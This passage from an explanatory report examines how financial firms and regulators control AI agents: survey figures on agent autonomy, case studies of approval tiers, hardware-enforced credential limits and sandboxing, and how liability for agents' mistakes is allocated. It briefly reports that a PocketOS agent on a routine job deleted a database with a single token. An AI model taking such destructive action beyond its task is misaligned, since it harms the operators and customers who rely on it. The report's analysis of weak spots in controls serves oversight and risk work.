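| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several kinds of agent. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that they describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The 2% represents roughly two firms, so one more would have raised it by half.

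The 46% figure is ambiguous because "within predefined rules" could describe an enforced limit or just an instruction in a prompt. Other answers suggest that firms are better at writing rules than at checking that they are followed. Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. For their most important third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. Some American brokers relied on similar assurances before the Market Access Rule.

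No more than 9% of the firms expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. Elsewhere, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times. In the Hong Kong regulator's survey of 20 large financial institutions and their local affiliates, 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them.

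A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, seems to contradict this picture. According to CIO Dive (2026), the report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, or about 58% of all the firms. The two surveys may define autonomy differently. If autonomy includes acting within predefined rules, 58% isn't far from the British 46%.

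### Three companies' controls

The case studies in IMDA's framework show what some companies enforce in practice. They are the companies' own accounts and don't report how often the controls failed.

Dayos, a business software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its AI agent handles the safest 60% without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the last 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. That seems optimistic, since withdrawing someone's access doesn't take back anything they already copied.

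Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, relies more on enforced limits. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues the agent a credential that lists the employee records it may use, the rules for expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. A protected part of the computer's hardware compares every action with the credential and blocks anything outside it. It also keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent, which receives only reference codes. The ceiling wouldn't stop the agent from paying one employee too much and another too little, so the individual amounts need a check too.

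Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks the user for approval before it runs a shell command, but one approval can apply permanently to that command or project. The program still asks again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for example because it has a second instruction added to the end.

GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced coding agents in stages. At first it barred them from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. It later allowed approved connections and let developers run agents in sandboxes, where an enforced limit replaces human approval for some commands.

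### Safeguards that grow with authority

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the whole financial system. In November 2026 it warned that as agents gain more freedom, they could amplify market swings and cash shortages if many of them respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A firm's own limits do little to prevent this, as the flash crash showed. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing committee member, gave a speech on the subject that month but did not call for new regulation.

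Chia Der Jiun, the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, says that the greater an agent's discretion and impact, "the stronger the assurance and controls needed" (*Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, The Straits Times). Members of a Bank of England advisory group said that one such control, predefined circuit breakers, may be appropriate for certain higher-risk uses (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

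This principle is sensible, but the number of permissions an agent has is a poor measure of its authority. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine job and needed only one token to delete the database. A company would have to base its safeguards on the worst thing an agent can do with its access, including any credentials it might find.

### Who bears the loss?

Regulators have been much clearer about who is responsible for an agent's conduct than about who pays for its mistakes. On 30 October 2026 the FCA and three other British regulators said that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The FCA adds that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if a supplier built the system. IMDA likewise holds the deploying organisation accountable.

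Suppose a bank's own agent moves a customer's savings into an unsuitable product without exceeding any limit. The bank can't excuse itself by blaming the agent or the supplier, or by showing that every limit worked. The amount the customer gets back depends on existing law and the facts of the case. The bank may then be able to recover the money from its supplier, depending largely on their contract. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) lists who bears liability as one of the points that firms now negotiate.

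Responsibility for losses is much less settled when the agent belongs to the customer. Suppose a customer lets a shopping agent spend up to $500 at approved shops, and it buys the wrong camera for $450. The customer granted the authority, the bank checked that authority, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Nobody exceeded a limit, but someone has to bear the loss if the shop won't take the camera back.

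Chia said in November that who bears responsibility when an agent transacts incorrectly or exceeds its instructions is unresolved. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that some banks are changing their user agreements to make customers responsible for what their agents do, and that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted outside agents' access to accounts.

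The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank learn whom an agent represents, what it may do and how reliable it is. This would help the bank refuse a $900 payment for a camera if the agent was authorized to spend only $500. It would also help settle a dispute if the bank let the payment through, but it wouldn't determine who has to pay for the camera.

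Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two startups proposed a different solution, the Agentic Risk Standard, in April 2026. As described by Fortune (2026), it would give users of agents protections like those of insurance and escrow, in which a third party holds money until a deal is complete. The researchers argue that if an agent loses its user's money, nobody currently has to repay it. That claim is too sweeping for a regulated firm's own agent, but it fairly describes the risk of using a personal one.

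Enforced caps would make such insurance easier to offer, because an insurer could calculate the most that one agent could lose. The insurer would still have to prepare for many claims at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 shopping agents with the same faulty update, losses could reach $5.1 million in six minutes.
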